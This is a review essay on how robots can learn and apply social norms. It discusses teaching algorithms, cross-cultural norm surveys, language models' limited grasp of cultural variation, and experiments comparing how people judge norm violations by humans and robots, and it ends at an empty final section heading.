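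Hsiung and colleagues tested several kinds of teacher, running each test 50 times. One kind scored each action by its long-term consequences, given the agent's current behavior. Agents with this teacher either reached the goal but entered many forbidden cells, or avoided forbidden cells but rarely reached the goal, depending on how much weight they gave to the future. Another kind judged only the latest action against the best possible path and added a penalty for entering a forbidden cell. Agents with this teacher did much better, entering few forbidden cells whatever weight they gave to the future and reaching the goal when that weight was high enough.

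Mixing instruction with this second kind of scoring also worked well. More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more scoring tended to increase success at the goal, but the exact proportions made only a modest difference. The best compromise seemed to be 70% instruction and 30% scoring.

Rosen, Hsiung and colleagues (2022), in *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, used the same approach and also let teachers say which rooms were acceptable to pass through, instead of how to move within each room. The robot learned faster and performed better. This makes sense because a statement about a room covers many individual steps at once and is closer to how people state norms.

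These tests provide little evidence about the 2020 design as a whole. The grid had only one context, so the agent never had to switch between sets of norms. The only norms were prohibitions, whereas the 2020 design relies mainly on prescriptions to guide the robot. The programmed teachers also knew the best path and never contradicted themselves.

The algorithm in the 2022 papers also represents norms as a reward function. Malle and colleagues had argued against this in 2020, when they wanted deontic force to be the common scale. The reward function makes the results hard to carry over to the cube. As Hsiung and colleagues acknowledge, different rewards can produce the same behavior, so a designer can't infer a norm's force from the learned reward for a color.

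### How people teach a robot

In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (Chi and Malle, 2023), people taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. For each action the robot proposed, they could either instruct it or evaluate the proposal, and 89.5% of them used both methods. This supports building robots that can learn from both, though the figure presumably includes people who switched methods only once.

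People adapted their teaching method to the difficulty of the task, the robot's latest action and its progress so far. In a related conference abstract, *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, Chi and Malle (2023) add that people's growing trust in the robot also affected their choice of method. The algorithm by Hsiung and colleagues received the two kinds of feedback in random order. They expect human teachers to do as well or better because people choose more systematically. They may be right, but a person who instructs only when the robot is struggling will give it fewer instructions about things it seems to have mastered, including any that it gets right by luck.

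Teaching also affects how much people trust the robot. Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, randomly assigned people either to teach a virtual healthcare robot or to supervise it over 15 trials. The robot went from making many mistakes to making almost none. Even when the robot learned slowly, teachers lost less trust during the early mistakes, trusted the robot more on additional tasks and took more credit for its improvement than supervisors did.

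But the experimenters controlled the robot's improvement, so the teachers deserved at most part of the credit for it, and some of their reason to trust the robot on new tasks was unfounded. Nurses who correct a hospital's robot might come to trust it more than its record justifies. A later paper by the same researchers, *Teaching methods shape expectations, but performance determines human trust in robot learners* (2025), suggests a limit to this effect.

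The two lines of research have therefore not yet been combined. The algorithm learned only from programs, and the people in the 2024 experiment taught a robot whose progress did not depend on their teaching. An experiment in which nurses correct a robot that learns from them would show whether ordinary corrections are consistent and complete enough to fix the errors in a list of norms.

### Trees and hard constraints

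*What Properties of Norms can we Implement in Robots?* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2023) examines which properties of human norms a robot's software could have. In it, the group proposes a different way of putting norms into a robot, using behavior trees, which are branching plans common in robotics and video games. One type of branch carries out its steps in order and stops if a step fails. Another tries alternatives until one works.

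For the delivery, a tree could check whether a doctor is in the room, wait if so, and then announce the robot, enter and hand over the medication. The tree's structure sets the order of steps, which was awkward to express with forces alone. Graded force is harder to include, because a basic tree ranks alternatives by position and has no numbers to compare. Malle, Rosen and colleagues argue that the approach is promising but discuss challenges they have not solved, so it too remains a proposal.

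Matthias Scheutz, who worked with Malle on the 2017 algorithm, has since tried another approach with Little. In their paper *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, an agent infers from expert demonstrations which actions are obligatory or permitted in a given state, and is then forced to take the obligatory ones. This greatly reduces the number of possibilities the agent has to explore. But if two obligations conflict, such as staying with a distressed patient and delivering urgent medication next door, the agent needs another rule to choose between them. The forces in the cube were meant to provide that rule.

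## Communities that disagree about the norms of a setting

A nurse who corrects a robot teaches it the norms of her ward. Staff at another hospital may hold different norms, and so may the patients and visitors in the same room. When the robot moves, it can keep some of the norms it learned, but how many depends on how much the communities disagree, and about which behaviors.

### Tight and loose societies

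*Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand et al., 2011) extended Price and Bouffard's grid to 33 nations. Between 2000 and 2003, 6,823 people rated how appropriate 12 behaviors, such as arguing, eating, flirting and singing, would be in 15 situations, such as a library, a funeral, a bus and a job interview. As in the original grid, a low average rating means high situational constraint, but here the average is for a whole nation.

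The same people rated six statements about their country, such as that others strongly disapprove when someone acts inappropriately. The researchers used the answers to score each nation from "loose" (weak norms and more tolerance of deviance) to "tight" (many strong norms and little tolerance of deviance). Scores ranged from 1.6 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan, with the United States at 5.1 and China at 7.9. Tightness was higher in nations with a history of dense population, territorial conflict and disease. Gelfand and colleagues think these conditions created a need for coordination, but they say the direction of cause needs more study.

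Tighter nations also had more situational constraint, but the correlation was 0.55, so one measure accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the other. A designer who knows that a country is tight can expect people there to object to more behaviors, but can't tell from that which ones.

People within a nation also differed a lot. Nation accounted for 13% of the variation in individual answers about tightness and 31% for constraint. The rest is disagreement between people of the same nation, plus noise. Gelfand and colleagues report high agreement within nations, with an average index of 0.85 for tightness, where 1 means identical answers. But this index rises with the number of questions. With six questions, 0.85 means that answers to a single question had about half the variance of random answers.

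Each sample had about 200 people, roughly half of them students, and usually came from one city or a few. Although participants in both places spoke Dutch, the samples from Groningen in the Netherlands and Leuven in Belgium scored 3.3 and 5.6, almost as far apart as the American and Chinese samples.

### What 90 societies share

Two decades later, researchers repeated most of this grid on a much larger scale in the Global Study of Everyday Norms. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports results from 25,422 people in 90 societies. They rated 15 behaviors in 10 situations on a six-point scale, coded from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each of the 150 behavior-situation pairs received about 54 ratings per society.

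The societies largely agreed on which behavior fits which place, and norms varied far more across situations than across societies. The researchers conclude that an ordinary behavior is probably about as acceptable in a given setting abroad as it is in the same setting at home.

Respondents also chose the main problem that someone who disapproves of a behavior would have with it. The options were that it is vulgar, inconsiderate or lacks sense, that nobody would disapprove, or that there is another problem. Kissing in a job interview struck people as vulgar, laughing out loud in a library as inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the movies as senseless. Societies with very different moral values gave nearly the same answers, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.96 across the 150 pairings of behavior and setting.

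Whether people see a behavior as vulgar depends mostly on the behavior itself. Other factors accounted for only 9% of the variation in concern about vulgarity, compared with 60% for inconsiderateness and 79% for lack of sense. A robot could therefore store "vulgar" as a fairly fixed property of an action, but it has to look at the setting to judge whether an action is inconsiderate.

To explain why societies differ, the researchers used Moral Foundations Theory, which separates concerns that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) from concerns that bind groups together (loyalty, authority and purity). Participants chose between the two kinds of concern in nine dilemmas, such as one between causing someone pain and being disloyal to one's kin. Average scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia, where people gave the most weight to binding concerns, to 1.3 in Sweden.

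Societies that put individuals first were more permissive overall, and individualism accounted for 57% of the differences in overall permissiveness. The estimated effect is 0.28 rating points per unit of individualism, so the gap between Ethiopia and Sweden corresponds to about 0.9 points on a scale that spans 5. As the researchers predicted, individualistic societies were also more tolerant of vulgar behavior and stricter about inconsiderate behavior, but these effects were smaller.

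Part of the overall difference may come from how people use rating scales. Respondents in some countries tend to choose higher or more extreme numbers whatever the question. Gelfand and colleagues adjusted each person's answers for this, whereas the main model in the Global Study uses the ratings as given. A tendency to give high ratings could make a society look permissive, but it couldn't easily make that society look both stricter about inconsiderate behavior and more relaxed about vulgar behavior.

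Norms in 22 societies had changed little since the 2000–2003 data were collected. The largest average changes were for crying (up 0.56 points), listening to music on headphones (up 0.48), flirting (down 0.34) and arguing (down 0.31). Ratings for crying rose in all 22 societies. A robot using a list of norms from 2003 would still be right about most of these behaviors today, but it might be too quick to treat a crying person as a disturbance.

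Given these results, a robot designer can use a list of norms from one country as a good first draft for another. The results are weaker evidence about hospitals and private homes, which were not among the ten situations. More than half of the participants were students, and the average age was 27, so the survey is also weak evidence of what elderly patients expect.

### Why language models can't replace local surveys

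A designer might ask a language model about the new country's norms instead of running a survey. Language models can predict American norms very well. When Strimling and colleagues had GPT-4.5 predict the average ratings in their grid of 555 American scenarios, its predictions were closer to the averages than any of the 555 participants' own ratings were.

Predicting how societies differ is much harder. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating for each of the 150 pairings in each of the 90 societies. The spread between societies in the models' estimates was only 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey.

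The models also often mixed up which societies were strict about a behavior. For a given pairing, their estimates correlated with the survey averages at only 0.23 to 0.33 across societies, which means they explained about 5% to 11% of the variance. Correcting for noise in the data raised the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40. The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviors such as talking and reading a newspaper, though robots will need norms for talking far more often than norms for kissing.

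Asking the models in the local language helped a little. In a test with 16 societies, it removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in spread, depending on the model. But when the researchers tested every combination of four societies and four languages, the added differences matched the real ones better in only two of the four models. Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the difference between them in either English or Arabic.

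When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth gave answers second closest to its United States estimates. If a robot queries such a model about what is appropriate without specifying a society, the answer will probably resemble the model's estimates of American norms.

Newer models may do better than these four. The survey averages are also an imperfect standard because they come from convenience samples. Still, the models' errors are large enough that a designer should check any model's answers against a local survey before relying on them.

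In *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction* (2025), Chinese and Belgian groups judged whether touch gestures between people and a robot were appropriate. Most groups found more of the gestures appropriate than inappropriate, but the results suggest that gestures a model generates for one culture may break another's touch norms.

### What Americans and Chinese want from a home robot

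The international surveys asked about people, but Li, Milani and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots’ Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, asked 301 Americans and 435 Chinese people what a home robot should do when norms conflict. Each person read 15 scenarios with a picture and rated two or three possible robot actions in each, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The paper reports six of the scenarios, and the table shows average ratings for three of them.

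| Scenario and robot action | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks about an outfit: judge it honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 |
| Someone asks about an outfit: be tactful | 3.94 | 5.14 |
| Emergency while the owner is in the bathroom: enter at once | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| Emergency while the owner is in the bathroom: knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| Person approaches on the wrong side of a hallway: keep right | 2.65 | 3.34 |
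| Person approaches on the wrong side of a hallway: make way for them | 5.61 | 4.64 |

Americans favored honesty in the outfit scenario and entering at once in the bathroom scenario, while the Chinese respondents favored tact and, by a small margin, knocking.

In the hallway, by contrast, both groups wanted the robot to make way, though the Chinese respondents felt less strongly about it. Li and colleagues conclude that Chinese participants would prefer the robot to keep right, but their rating for this was 3.34, below the midpoint of 4.

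The two samples differed in more than nationality. The Americans were 40.6 years old on average and the Chinese 30.9. About half of the Americans were men, compared with 36% of the Chinese. The samples also came from different online panels, Mechanical Turk and the Chinese site Wjx. The paper doesn't report the national differences with age and gender held constant, so age might explain part of them if younger people in any country want more tact from a robot.

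A general habit of giving milder ratings could explain the hallway difference, since both groups ranked the actions in the same order. It can't explain the reversals for the outfit and the bathroom, because milder ratings weaken a preference without reversing it. Differences in age, gender or panel could still have caused the reversals.

Ratings also vary a lot within each country. Given that spread, a randomly chosen American would give a higher rating to entering the bathroom at once than a randomly chosen Chinese respondent would only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. A robot that guessed its owner's wishes from nationality alone would often be wrong.

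Preferences also depended on details of the situation. Chinese respondents preferred tact when the outfit belonged to the owner (5.40 for tact against 4.16 for honesty) or to a friend (5.63 against 4.20), but honesty when it belonged to a stranger (5.61 for honesty against 4.47 for tact). The relationship made no significant difference to the Americans. "Be tactful in China" would therefore be a poor rule for a robot, because the preference there depends on whose outfit it is. In the bathroom scenario, people were more willing to have the robot come straight in for a fire than for a burst pipe.

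The largest difference between the countries may come from beliefs about danger rather than from norms. In another scenario, a robot overhears that a dinner guest may be allergic to a dish. Both groups most wanted it to tell the owner discreetly. But the Chinese respondents rated doing nothing at 4.21 and the Americans at 1.66, a gap that accounted for 39% of the variation in these ratings. Li and colleagues suggest that food allergies are less common in Asia and that people there take them less seriously. If so, respondents in both countries may agree that a robot should protect guests and disagree only about the danger. A designer should correct a false belief about danger rather than build it into the robot as a norm.

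Because the paper presents the six scenarios as the most informative ones, the differences in the other nine may be smaller.

### Disagreement within one country about a care robot

People in a single country can also disagree about what a robot may do. Researchers asked 223 American online workers about Annie, a patient who refuses to take her medicine. They listed 12 things a care robot could do, from repeating the request to telling her doctor or physically restraining her. Six affected Annie's privacy and six her autonomy. For each of eight medical conditions she might develop, from very mild to severe, respondents marked every action they considered permissible.

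Respondents also ranked the actions by how much each one violated Annie's privacy or autonomy. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.64 for autonomy and 0.37 for privacy. With this many people, W is almost the same as the average correlation between two people's rankings, so two respondents picked at random would agree only loosely on which privacy violations are worse.

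For about half of the 96 combinations of action and condition, more than 75% of respondents gave the same answer. From these areas of agreement the researchers drew five rules:

1. Always repeat the request.
2. Never restrain the patient.
3. Always do something if the patient would otherwise develop acute schizophrenia.
4. For a severe condition, record the refusal and inform the doctor or a trusted person.
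5. Never limit the patient's autonomy when the condition is mild.

The researchers wanted rules that almost everyone accepts, but 75% agreement is a low threshold for that. Agreement on a yes-or-no question can't fall below 50%, and at 75% one person in four still disagrees. The rules also go beyond what respondents said. Respondents judged which actions were permissible, but the researchers turned permission to repeat the request into a requirement to repeat it, which could matter to a patient who hears the same request five times.

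Respondents agreed least in the cases where a robot most needs guidance. They were divided over minor privacy violations when the illness was mild, and over limiting a patient's autonomy when it was severe. The researchers expect more agreement about a real robot in a specific place, because people would no longer have to guess what it can do. This is plausible, but the survey did not test it. Few respondents worked in health care, so nurses might set different limits.

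Asking about values instead of actions probably wouldn't settle such cases. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), which compared caregivers' views, found that participants often cited the same ethical consideration both for and against using care robots. We can't tell from a community's concern for safety, for example, whether it wants a robot to report a patient who skips her pills.

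### Whose norm to follow in a shared space

Suppose 12 residents share the lounge of a care home, and a robot could announce visitors aloud. Seven mildly like this, and five strongly object because it wakes them. The robot's designers could settle the disagreement in several ways.

If seven residents want a robot to make announcements and five don't, majority rule has the robot make them. This rule is easy to explain to residents, but it doesn't account for how strongly people feel. If the seven would each give the announcements a force of 0.2 and the five would each give them −0.8, the objections add up to 4.0 and the support to 1.4. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) attaches a positive weight to each norm of a vacuum-cleaning robot, so that the robot can decide which to obey when it can't obey all of them. But somebody has to choose the weights, and if residents supply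 them, anyone who exaggerates gains influence.

A majority can also be hard to identify. A survey of 100 people is too small to distinguish 51% support for a norm from 49%. Even when the majority is clear, following it might mean overruling the same minority every time.

The robot could instead follow the strictest norm and avoid anything that some group prohibits. In the lounge it would stay silent, which would barely inconvenience the seven residents. This works well for optional actions, but the prohibitions add up as more groups share a space. If five groups each prohibited a different, randomly chosen 10% of the robot's actions, about 41% of them would be off limits. The real share would probably be smaller, because the Global Study shows that communities largely object to the same things.

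Following the strictest norm also fails when people demand conflicting actions. In the bathroom emergency, one person may want the robot to come in at once and another may want it to knock. Neither demand is stricter, and doing nothing would violate both.

In a private home, the owner's norm is the obvious one for a robot to follow, but other people affected by the robot may disagree with it. When Li and colleagues asked whether a robot should give evidence about an accident that its owner may have caused, the most popular answer was that it should do so only if the owner tells it to (5.40). Always telling the truth scored 4.71, and giving evidence only when it helps the owner scored 3.95. The respondents were imagining themselves as the owner, and the person who had been hit would probably answer differently. The Americans rated always telling the truth at 4.70 when they imagined they were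 not responsible for the accident and at 3.99 when they imagined they were.

Owners may also disagree with each other. The house rules in Kim and colleagues' simulated homes don't settle every conflict, so their test also includes cases where two residents want incompatible things and the robot should not simply carry out one side's request. For example, one resident asks the robot for scissors, and another picks up the only pair just before the robot reaches it. The robot should point out that someone had asked for them. In a hospital, the owner is an institution whose rules the patients didn't choose.

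Finally, the robot could ask. Both groups in the survey by Li and colleagues preferred asking when a robot had to order groceries without knowing how to pay. Asking the owner scored 5.97 in the United States and 5.35 in China, compared with 3.72 and 4.47 for looking up the payment method in past orders. But asking takes time, which a robot doesn't have in a fire. Asking in front of others can also embarrass people or push them to agree, and a robot that asks one person learns only that person's norm.

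A combination of approaches seems best. The robot should avoid optional actions that anyone strongly objects to, and ask about disagreements that keep coming up, preferably in private. In a home, it can follow the owner's wishes in matters that affect only the household. Designers have to decide beforehand what the robot should do in emergencies, using a survey that includes the people it might have to rescue.

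### Objections to copying prevailing norms

Some philosophers object that a norm isn't good just because people follow it, so a robot that follows prevailing norms may behave badly. They list seven ways copying norms can go wrong, several of which directly concern surveys, but they don't want researchers to give up on such robots.

A team that compiles a list of norms may not notice its own bias. For example, a receptionist robot in western Europe might politely ask visitors to uncover their faces because its designers consider this normal, which would offend Muslim women who cover their faces for religious reasons. Surveying minorities separately would help, as would checking whether respondents share an answer, as anthropologists do. But both require designers to know which groups to include.

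If experts choose the norms instead, the result may be paternalistic. The philosophers imagine a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word and so forces its users to avoid swearing. This objection is strong against robots that enforce norms on people but much weaker against robots that only follow norms, because a robot that never swears doesn't stop anyone else from swearing.

Letting users vote avoids paternalism but risks a tyranny of the majority. Most white Americans once supported racial segregation, and a robot that learned its norms from a survey at the time would have enforced it. Requiring a larger majority would not have helped, since harmful norms can be very popular. A better safeguard is to use other sources besides surveys. Malle and colleagues would add legal and moral norms to the starting list whatever respondents say. Someone must still choose those moral norms,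 but this prevents a popular vote from overriding basic rights.

People may also report norms that they privately reject. Many college students dislike binge drinking but go along with it because they think their friends approve, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. A robot that copied the apparent norm would make it look even more popular. A robot that learns only by watching is more likely to make this mistake than one that learns from a private survey. Designers can detect this pattern with the kind of paired questions described earlier, which researchers used to discover it.

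The philosophers recommend focus groups, in which people can discuss whether they truly endorse a norm. This could backfire if participants are afraid to disagree in front of their peers. Collecting private answers first and then discussing them would be safer.

People can also keep habits they have rejected. Employees who sincerely believe in equality may still listen more closely to men, and may recommend a male voice for a robot that gives instructions. A survey about the robot's voice would record the habit. Designers could also ask employees whether they believe men and women should be treated equally. When the two answers conflict, the principle of equality seems the better guide, though some users may find the resulting robot irritating.

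Norms also go out of date. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Europeans stopped shaking hands within weeks. A robot that saw the first people refuse a handshake could not have known whether they were being rude or starting a new norm. The small changes in the Global Study suggest that sudden shifts are rare for everyday behavior, so a survey every few years may be enough for most norms, but someone has to tell the robot about sudden changes.

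Robots may change the norms they were meant to follow. People who regularly give orders to voice assistants may start to sound curt with other people. Patients who share a ward with a nurse-like robot have to learn what they can't ask it for, such as more painkillers, and they and the nurses may come to resent the extra effort. A survey taken before the robot arrives can't measure these changes. Designers would have to survey the same people again after they have lived with the robot for a while, and be willing to remove it if those people preferred the ward without it.

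## Whether people expect robots to follow human norms

In most of the surveys described so far, people reported how other people should behave. Designers who load the answers into a robot assume that a norm for a human visitor or nurse also holds for a robot in the same place. The home-robot survey in the United States and China included questions about robots but not the same questions about people, so it can't test this assumption.

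Under Malle and colleagues' definition, an instruction is a norm for a robot only if people demand that the robot follow it. They also count the agent's role as part of the context. A robot that assists nurses might take on the norms of a human assistant, or people might see "robot" as a role with its own norms.

### Arguments for and against

*Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, a study of how preschoolers evaluate humans and robots, draws on research called "computers are social actors", which shows that people often spontaneously apply human social expectations to machines. Lawrence also reports, in a review of earlier research, that people expect robots not to block their way or interrupt their conversations.

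Many norms also protect someone other than the person who follows them. Noise wakes a patient whether a nurse or a robot makes it, so the reason for keeping quiet is the same for both.

Other norms depend on what the agent is like. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that AI systems lack some of the traits that norms between people rest on. They can meet some human needs without tiring or expecting payment or care in return. People may therefore expect different things of them than of a human in a similar role. For example, a considerate patient might hesitate to call a tired nurse at 3 a.m. for a glass of water, but would not have the same reason to hesitate with a robot.

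The paper also warns that people may apply human norms to AI where those norms don't fit or don't serve people's interests. A patient might expect a friendly robot to keep a secret, as a friend would, even though the robot sends its recordings to the hospital. So even if people expect the same of robots and humans, designers have to ask whether the robot can meet those expectations.

Permissions probably carry over to robots least well, because many of them serve the needs of the person who has them. A robot that reshelves books in a library has little use for permission to read, sit down or use the computers. Prohibitions against disturbing or harming others should carry over best.

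### Rating the same act by a human and a robot

Two of the researchers behind the survey about Annie, the patient who refuses her medicine, later worked with two colleagues to test the assumption that people expect robots to follow human norms. They ran four survey studies at the University of Cincinnati and two at the University of Hamburg, and published them in 2023. Using different samples and methods, they compared what people consider acceptable and ethical for a care robot and for a human caregiver. They found little evidence that people hold the two to different standards, and concluded that designers can model ethical norms for robots on those for people.

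But failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. Suppose 50 people rate a caregiver's action and 50 others rate the same action by a robot. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the two averages is about 0.4 standard deviations, so the survey could easily miss a modest difference. To show that the difference is smaller than 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need about 430 people in each group, even if the true difference were zero.

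The same four researchers did find a difference in their follow-up. Jorgenson, Willems and colleagues (2024), in *Humans and robots are nearly ethically equivalent*, report two new online experiments and a new analysis of data from *How Humans Judge Machines*, a 2021 book by Hidalgo and colleagues. People tended to rate a robot's actions as slightly less ethical than the same actions by a human. The differences were minor and depended on the scenario. (Lawrence's review describes the earlier caregiver surveys as showing that people find actions more permissible from a human, which fits the follow-up better than the researchers' own summary of those surveys.)

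Jorgenson and colleagues conclude that existing rules for human conduct can supply the rules for robots. This is a reasonable starting point, but although the average difference between people's norms for humans and for robots is small, people could still be stricter with robots in some situations and more lenient in others. A robot needs the right norm for each situation.

*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 randomized experiments, apparently the ones whose data Jorgenson and colleagues reanalyzed. The original researchers concluded that people judge machines by the outcome of an action and humans more by their intentions. Their conclusion and Jorgenson's could both be right, since people can give similar ratings for different reasons. The difference would matter when a good intention leads to a bad result. If a pharmacist mislabels a bottle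 and a nurse gives a patient the wrong pill, people may excuse the nurse but not a robot that made the same mistake, even though the norm is the same for both.

### Everyday behaviors

Maartje de Graaf and Malle compared how people judge more ordinary behavior by humans and by robots. According to Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, each participant read short descriptions of behaviors performed by only humans or only robots. Participants rated how desirable and how intentional each behavior was, from −5 to 5, and how surprising it was, from 0 to 7.

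In one description, a robot nurse gives tea to a man with high blood pressure who has asked for a second cup of coffee. In another, a robot assistant that is sorting files answers "Not now, please" when the managing director asks it to get lunch.

De Graaf and Malle found that people judged some behaviors similarly whether a human or a robot performed them, and judged others differently. According to Lawrence's review, social norms and stereotypes influenced such judgments. The similarly judged behaviors show that human norms can carry over to robots, but not how often they do, because the researchers sorted the behaviors into sets by whether the ratings matched.

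People also don't necessarily demand the behaviors they find desirable. In one of the scenarios, a robot nurse brings a sick boy a big present. People may like this, but nobody would reprimand a nurse who came without one. Desirability ratings share this weakness with the appropriateness ratings from the 1970s.

*Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* used four positive and four negative behaviors with 90 participants. They rated the positive behaviors as about equally desirable in a human and a humanoid robot, and the negative ones as somewhat less undesirable in the robot (an average of 2.41, against 1.82 for the human, where higher means more desirable).

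Each person gave several ratings, but the analysis treated all the ratings as independent, so it overstates the evidence. If one person's ratings of the four negative behaviors correlate at about 0.3, the test statistic falls from 3.1 to about 2.3, which is still significant but less clearly so.

Here people were more lenient toward the robot, whereas Jorgenson and colleagues found them slightly stricter. The studies used different scenarios and questions, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. People may forgive a robot's rudeness because they think it doesn't know better, and distrust its choices about a patient's care for the same reason.

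A designer can't settle such cases by asking a language model, at least not one like GPT-4. Wachowiak and colleagues had several models rate the behaviors from the two studies. For behaviors that people judged alike in humans and robots, GPT-4's ratings correlated strongly with people's (0.83 on average). For the others, the researchers compared the gaps between the ratings for a human and for a robot. GPT-4's gaps correlated with people's at 0.64 for intentionality, 0.20 for desirability and 0.03 for surprisingness. The models tended to give a behavior the same score whoever performed it.

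Some of this failure may come from the data. When researchers select the behaviors with the largest gaps, they include some gaps that arose by chance, which no model could predict. Newer models may also do better than GPT-4, which is several generations old.

### When a robot breaks a norm

If people hold robots to human norms, they should mind when a robot breaks one. Lawrence and colleagues tested this with a real robot in the scavenger hunt mentioned earlier. They recruited 62 people with an average age of about 24 and analyzed data from 60. Half played against a robot that kept the rules, and half against one that broke four of them.

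Each player had five turns to find objects in a laboratory, and participants believed they would earn $2 per object. The researchers also told them to keep their voices down because colleagues nearby were doing noise-sensitive work. Hidden operators controlled much of what the robot did. In its last four turns, the norm-breaking robot did the following:

1. It rammed two boxes marked "Fragile" to reach an object.
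2. It ran over its time and used up half of the participant's next turn.
3. It made a loud noise when it found an object.
4. It took a cup from the participant's bin, which cost the participant $2.

Lawrence classifies ramming the boxes and taking the cup as violations of injunctive norms, and the other two as violations of descriptive norms. The table shows average scores after the game. The last column gives the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation.

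| Measure (possible scores) | Robot kept the norms | Robot broke the norms | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (5–25) | 14.65 | 12.57 | 0.52 |
| Discomfort (6–30) | 11.55 | 14.80 | 0.81 |
| Enjoyment (9–45) | 37.58 | 35.03 | 0.53 |
| Competence (5–25) | 18.94 | 17.87 | 0.35 |
| Warmth (5–25) | 13.23 | 13.30 | 0.02 |

The differences in trust, discomfort and enjoyment were statistically significant. The discomfort result is the most solid because it would remain significant after a correction for testing several measures. The trust result would not, and the true difference in trust could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 4 points.

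Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues (2023) conclude in *The Impact of Social Norm Violations on Participants' Perception* that participants expected the robot to follow both injunctive and descriptive norms. But the experiment can't separate the effects of violating each kind of norm, because everyone in the norm-breaking group saw all four violations before answering the questionnaires.

The robot also broke explicit rules when it violated the supposedly descriptive norms, because the researchers had asked participants to be quiet and had set time limits. To test a descriptive norm alone, researchers would need the robot to do something unusual that nobody had forbidden, such as facing the wall while it waits its turn.

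Participants rated the severity of each violation separately, and these ratings don't follow the division between injunctive and descriptive norms either. Only the noise and the theft scored significantly above the midpoint of the scale. People were personally bothered by the theft and the lost time, the two violations in which they lost something.

Some of the lower trust and enjoyment may have come from losing. Participants usually beat the robot that kept the rules, but the norm-breaking robot often won by one object, partly because it stole one. A loud noise is also unpleasant whether or not it breaks a norm.

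*Examining the Impact of Robot Norm Violations on Participants’ Trust, Discomfort, Behaviour* (Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe the same experiment, with additional measures. Participants facing the norm-breaking robot spoke more and showed more emotion, including anger and surprise but also amusement. The researchers also report that these participants were more stressed. According to the thesis, the stress data come from only 25 people because of faulty sensors and other technical problems. Skin measurements showed more arousal during the violations than during quiet reading, but heart measurements showed no significant change. Since amusement also causes arousal, these data can't show that people were upset.

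The 2025 abstract also reports that the violations reduced the robot's perceived competence. In the thesis, the difference in competence was not significant (p = 0.18), so this claim has less support than the others.

The experiment also had no human who broke the same rules. It shows that people dislike a robot that rams boxes and steals, but not whether they dislike this as much as they would in a person. Lawrence's review describes a few studies that did make such comparisons, and their results differ:

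- In a game of rock-paper-scissors, people reacted strongly to a robot that cheated, and rated it as less warm and less competent than a human who cheated.
- When someone approached in a way that broke a norm, people compensated more for a human than for a robot.
- In videos of a robot littering or cutting in line, people tended to dismiss its behavior as unintentional or implausible.

If people see a robot's norm violation as a malfunction, they have no reason to reprimand the robot. A robot that learns norms from reprimands would then miss many of its mistakes, even though people noticed them.

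How people interpret a robot's mistakes may depend on how human it seems. IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says* describes an experiment in which 50 people talked and made decisions with a humanoid robot. Its errors seemed mechanical when it showed no emotion, but when it was expressive, people perceived the same errors as social violations and trusted it less. People might therefore tolerate behavior from a plain delivery cart on a ward that would offend them from a robot with a face.

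### Where expectations seem to differ

People seem to expect robots, like humans, to return the treatment they receive. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios*, Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues (2024) had 24 students sit with a customer while a robot waiter served them. Students generally disliked a rude robot, but many found its rudeness fairer and more justifiable if the customer had been rude first. The study had no human waiter for comparison, and the students were taking a course in human-robot interaction, which may have made them unusually willing to see the robot as a social partner.

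Robots may need to object to someone's behavior differently than a person would. In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues showed 200 online participants videos in which a person asks a robot to do something wrong while a teammate is out of the room. The requests ranged from tampering with the teammate's payment code to a playful prank. The robot refused either directly, in plain or formal words, or indirectly, with hints or overly friendly language. Participants found the indirect replies less appropriate, and some described them as uncanny or irritating.

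Mott and colleagues argue that robots shouldn't soften criticism with hints and friendliness, as people often do. They may be right, but their videos didn't include a person giving the same replies for comparison. The friendly style also included passive-aggressive remarks, which would also annoy people if a colleague made them.

People also object to machines making certain decisions. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, by Bigman and Gray, reports nine studies that found this for driving, legal, medical and military decisions, partly because people think machines lack a complete mind. A ward might allow an experienced nurse to decide that a patient can skip a pill, but not allow a robot to do the same. A robot that followed a list of norms for nurses would then have a permission that people don't want it to have.

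Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, gave people a dilemma in which a train will kill four miners unless someone diverts it toward a single miner. People blamed a human more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found the same pattern for a mechanical-looking robot but not for a humanoid one.

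### A study that would compare the norms directly

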